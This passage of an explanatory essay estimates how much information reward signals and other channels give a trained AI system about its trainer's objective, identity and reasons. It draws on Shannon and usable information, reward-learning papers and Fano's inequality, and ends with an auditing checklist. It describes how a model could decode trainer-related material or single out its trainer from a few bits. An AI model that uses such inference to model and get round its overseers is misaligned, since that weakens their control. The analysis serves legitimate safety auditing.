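At the other extreme, the learner knows the reward rule before training starts. Suppose a trainer rewards a system for winning at chess, and the system has the published rules. The learner then has no uncertainty about F, so I(θ; F) is zero. Even after a million games, the rewards have given the learner no new information about the rule or why the trainer wanted a chess player.

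This holds only if the learner knows the rule completely. If the trainer also deducts an undisclosed penalty for slow moves, the learner can discover it. Even a learner that is 99% sure the published rule is the real one has 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and a single win without a reward could reverse that belief.

The games themselves may also reveal information about the trainer. If the trainer programs the opponent, its openings may reflect the trainer's tastes, and the learner sees those openings during play. The chain does not count this information because it arrives through the trajectory.

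#### What the count leaves out

A chess player can learn something even if it learns nothing about the rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Because it used no human games, and its training method and the rules of the games are short to write down, it learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues consider this description plainly wrong.

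Shannon's measure assumes a learner that can compute every consequence of what it knows. The best move in any chess position follows from the rules, so a learner that knows the rules and has unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about it. A real learner has limited computing power, so it is uncertain about the best move and reduces that uncertainty by trying moves and seeing which ones win.

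Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for observers with limited abilities. One first lists the predictors the observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

(lowest expected surprise about Y without X) − (lowest expected surprise about Y with X),

where the surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value, and "lowest" means the best predictor on the list. If the list contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

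For example, a spy intercepts an encrypted message that says whether an attack will come at dawn or at dusk, and both are equally likely. The message contains 1 bit of Shannon information about the attack. If none of the spy's predictors can break the code, the usable information is zero. Decrypting the message with a computer raises the usable information to 1 bit, an increase that the data-processing inequality forbids for Shannon information.

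This weakens any limit on what a learner can know about its trainer. Suppose the base model's training data included a long memo about the objective, encrypted with a 128-bit key. An ideal learner could try every key until one produced readable English, so by Shannon's measure it already knows what the memo says. A real learner can't try that many keys, but if 128 rewards each gave it one bit of the key, it could then read the whole memo, even though by Shannon's measure those rewards added no information about the objective.

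Encrypted memos are presumably rare in training data. A more common case is a model that was trained on everything its trainer has published but has not learned to connect that material with its current task. A few rewards may be enough for it to learn the connection.

Neither of the newer measures can yet replace the Shannon count. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues propose, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One rough estimate of it is the area between the training loss curve and the curve's final level. But epiplexity covers every kind of structure and doesn't separately measure structure that concerns the trainer.

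Usable information is defined relative to a target, so one could in principle measure how well a given set of predictors can predict the objective from the weights. This would take many training runs with different objectives, because the error in Xu and colleagues' estimate typically shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of examples.

A limit can also hold long before any method comes near it. Lu and colleagues recount that Shannon's approach to communication was "information first, then computation". He established the limits in the 1940s, methods that could reach them appeared in the 1960s, and practical versions followed in the 1990s. The 448,000 bits are a limit of this kind, and a real training method may take in far less.

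### How a learner can act well and know little

Research on reward learning shows that a learner may need to know little of its trainer's objective to perform well. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees no rewards in its episodes and has to ask an expert about them. Each answer takes the expert a lot of effort, so the learner should ask only what it needs to know.

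In the paper's introductory example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can take only four steps. Only two routes could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can find the best route by asking two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

Suppose the person's rating of each food is equally likely to be any of eight values, independently of the others. The four ratings take 12 bits to specify, and the answers to the two questions provide 6 of them. If the routes differ only in that one has the apple and the other the corn, the robot could instead ask which of the two foods the person prefers. The answer provides at most 1 bit, but it lets the robot choose the better route while knowing almost nothing else about the person's tastes.

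Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) automates this choice of questions.

1. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws samples from this distribution and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of candidates that might be optimal.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
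4. It updates its distribution and repeats the process.

The difference in value between two policies matters more than the value of either one. If the ratings are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, the difference between the apple route and the corn route has a variance of 2. Learning the apple's exact rating reduces this to 1, and then learning the corn's reduces it to 0. Learning the cherry's rating makes the robot more certain of each route's value, but the variance of the difference stays at 2.

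Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of their movement. The table gives the regret of the final policy after 20 questions.

| How the learner chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| For the most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
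| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Seeking information about the whole reward function did slightly worse than asking at random, because the learner spent questions on parts of the corridor that its policy would not reach for a long time. IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall, but it took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. On standard movement tasks it did better on average, but did worse than random questions on a few.

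The learner's ignorance would matter in a new environment. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward function that generalises, because they designed IDRL to find a good policy in one environment. If someone moved the pear next to the robot's starting point, the robot would have to ask about it.

#### Two aims for the same learner

Later research treats learning the reward and learning to act as separate aims. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that infers an unknown reward function by watching an expert and chooses where each demonstration starts. Of their two rules for choosing, Reward-EIG picks the start expected to give the most information about the reward function, while PAC-EIG picks the one expected to reveal the most about where the learner's own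 policy loses reward.

The rules can give different results once the learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state. A learner that only has to act well needs no more demonstrations there, but one that has to identify the reward function may still request them to find out how much worse the action is.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes such questions practical in larger problems. In a simulated Moon landing, a learner that used Reward-EIG and one that aimed to reduce its risk of regret both clearly outperformed a learner that asked at random. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses new environments by having the learner ask for demonstrations under several sets of dynamics (the rules for where each action leads). The learner picks the dynamics that would give it the most new information.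 So how much a system learns about its trainer depends partly on whether its designers built it to find out, and on how varied its training environments are.

#### Rewards for only some states

A trainer can also leave most of the reward rule unseen. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) start with a large record of behaviour that contains no rewards, and they can add reward labels to only a limited number of states. The learner assumes the reward is zero in every unlabelled state and works out a policy. In one small test problem, with reward labels for only half of the states, the learner achieved an average return of 7.7, when the best possible was 8.0.

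Which states are labelled matters greatly. In a problem with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling half of the states at random earned 0.7 out of 1. Methods that favoured commonly visited or promising states earned only 0.2, because they tended to miss the passage. No simple method was best in every problem. The best sets of labels that Chaudhari and colleagues found usually covered the states along the best paths, states from which a learner could return to them, and states with penalties.

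The trainer's choice of which states to label may itself reveal the objective. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 states out of 50. If the trainer chooses them because of what they show about the objective, and the learner can see which states have labels, the choice can carry up to 47 bits. Pass-or-fail labels on those 25 states carry at most 25 bits, so counting only the labels would miss most of what the learner could have found out.

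### What an optimal policy reveals

One can also ask what an outsider could infer from the finished policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove an exact answer for the environment. They consider n states with m actions in each, and an observer who knows the reward but has no idea where the actions lead. If the observer learns which deterministic policy is optimal, this provides exactly

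n × log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

The proof relies on a symmetry between policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment and we swap the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions wherever the two differ, the other policy becomes optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Harwood and colleagues also show that ties have probability zero, so knowing the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal shares. In the example, the optimal policy reveals 20 bits about the environment, while a full description takes 360 independent probabilities and therefore infinitely many bits.

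These bits are about how the world works, since the reward is fixed throughout. By the same symmetry, this observer considers all mⁿ policies equally likely to be optimal for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer no information about the reward, just as someone who watches a stranger press buttons on an unfamiliar machine can't tell what the stranger wants.

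An observer who knows where the actions lead can learn more from the policy, up to 20 bits about the objective, because there are only 4¹⁰ possible policies. The amount may be much smaller. For instance, if two actions in some state lead to the same place, no reward that depends only on states could make one better than the other.

The theorem covers only policies that are perfectly optimal, have no memory and always do the same thing in the same state. Harwood and colleagues leave other kinds for later work. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, so 20 bits is not a limit on what the weights contain. Two networks may take identical actions while one stores much more about its trainer.

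### Why a few bits can be enough

Even a low ceiling on the number of bits does not rule out a learner identifying the trainer. Singling out one person among eight billion takes log₂ 8,000,000,000, or about 33 bits, and the million-episode run could carry 13,600 times as much. The ceiling allows a learner to obtain 33 bits from 33 rewards at a pass rate of 0.5, or from 409 rewards at a pass rate of 0.01. To identify the trainer this way, the learner would have to make exactly the right attempts, and few reward rules depend so directly on who the trainer is.

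Even with a ceiling well below 33 bits, a learner may guess correctly fairly often. By a simple version of Fano's inequality, a learner with I bits about which of n equally likely candidates is right can name the correct one with probability at most (I + 1)/log₂ n. For 10 bits and eight billion people, this bound is about one in three. A learner could nearly reach it if three runs in ten revealed the person's identity and the other seven revealed nothing, since the average would be about 10 bits.

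Fewer bits are enough when the learner starts with a strong prior. Suppose a model has narrowed its trainer's objective down to two possibilities and assigns them equal probability. Either the trainer wants it to admit when it doesn't know an answer, or the trainer wants a confident guess every time. The model answers "I don't know" to a question and gets a reward, from a rule that makes the wrong reward decision one time in ten. The odds in favour of the first possibility are now 9 to 1. After two more such rewards they are 729 to 1, so the model assigns that possibility a probability of 99.9%. The three rewards have together provided almost 1 bit of information about the objective.

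The number of bits that rewards add is also a poor guide to how much the learner knows at the end, because it measures only the expected fall in uncertainty. Rewards give 2 bits both to a system whose uncertainty about the objective falls from 40 bits to 38 and to one whose uncertainty falls from 2 bits to zero, but only the second ends up knowing exactly what its trainer wants. Language models resemble the second system more than the warehouse robot does, because they have read so much before their first reward, possibly including their trainers' own writing.

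### Checklist for a claim that rewards revealed little about the trainer

One can check the following before accepting a claim that a system had too few rewards, or rewards that were too simple, to find out much about its trainer.

1. Find out what the claim counts as the objective. The trainer's identity, the trainer's reasons and the reward rule are different targets, and a limit on one may not apply to another.
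2. Ask which link in the chain provides the limit. For the million-episode run, the rewards allow 448,000 bits, which is no basis for saying "little". The claim would need a narrow choice of rule, as with the 1,024 test suites, or very little storage.
3. Recalculate the ceiling from the pass rate at each stage. The average pass rate is a safe shortcut, but using the rate from the easiest or hardest stage for the whole run would make the ceiling too low.
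4. Look at the form of the feedback. A score for each step, or a choice between several answers, can carry more than 1 bit. If the trainer writes comments, then at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token a comment of 100 tokens carries about 300.
5. Ask who chose the problems and which attempts to score, and whether the learner could see those choices. They can reveal more about the objective than the scores do.
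6. Compare the limit with the number of bits that would matter. A limit of 40 bits sounds tiny beside a model with billions of weights, but it is more than enough to identify a person.
7. Test what the system could already work out about the objective before the first reward. If it had two plausible candidates, a single bit may have settled the matter.
8. Allow for limited computing power. A system may come to use facts about its trainer that it had all along, and a Shannon count of the rewards will not show this. Asking the system the same questions before and after training may.
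9. Remember that the count covers the rewards alone. Instructions, pre-training text, tool outputs, visible test files and conversations with users can all describe the trainer, and a strict limit on the rewards puts no limit on any of them.
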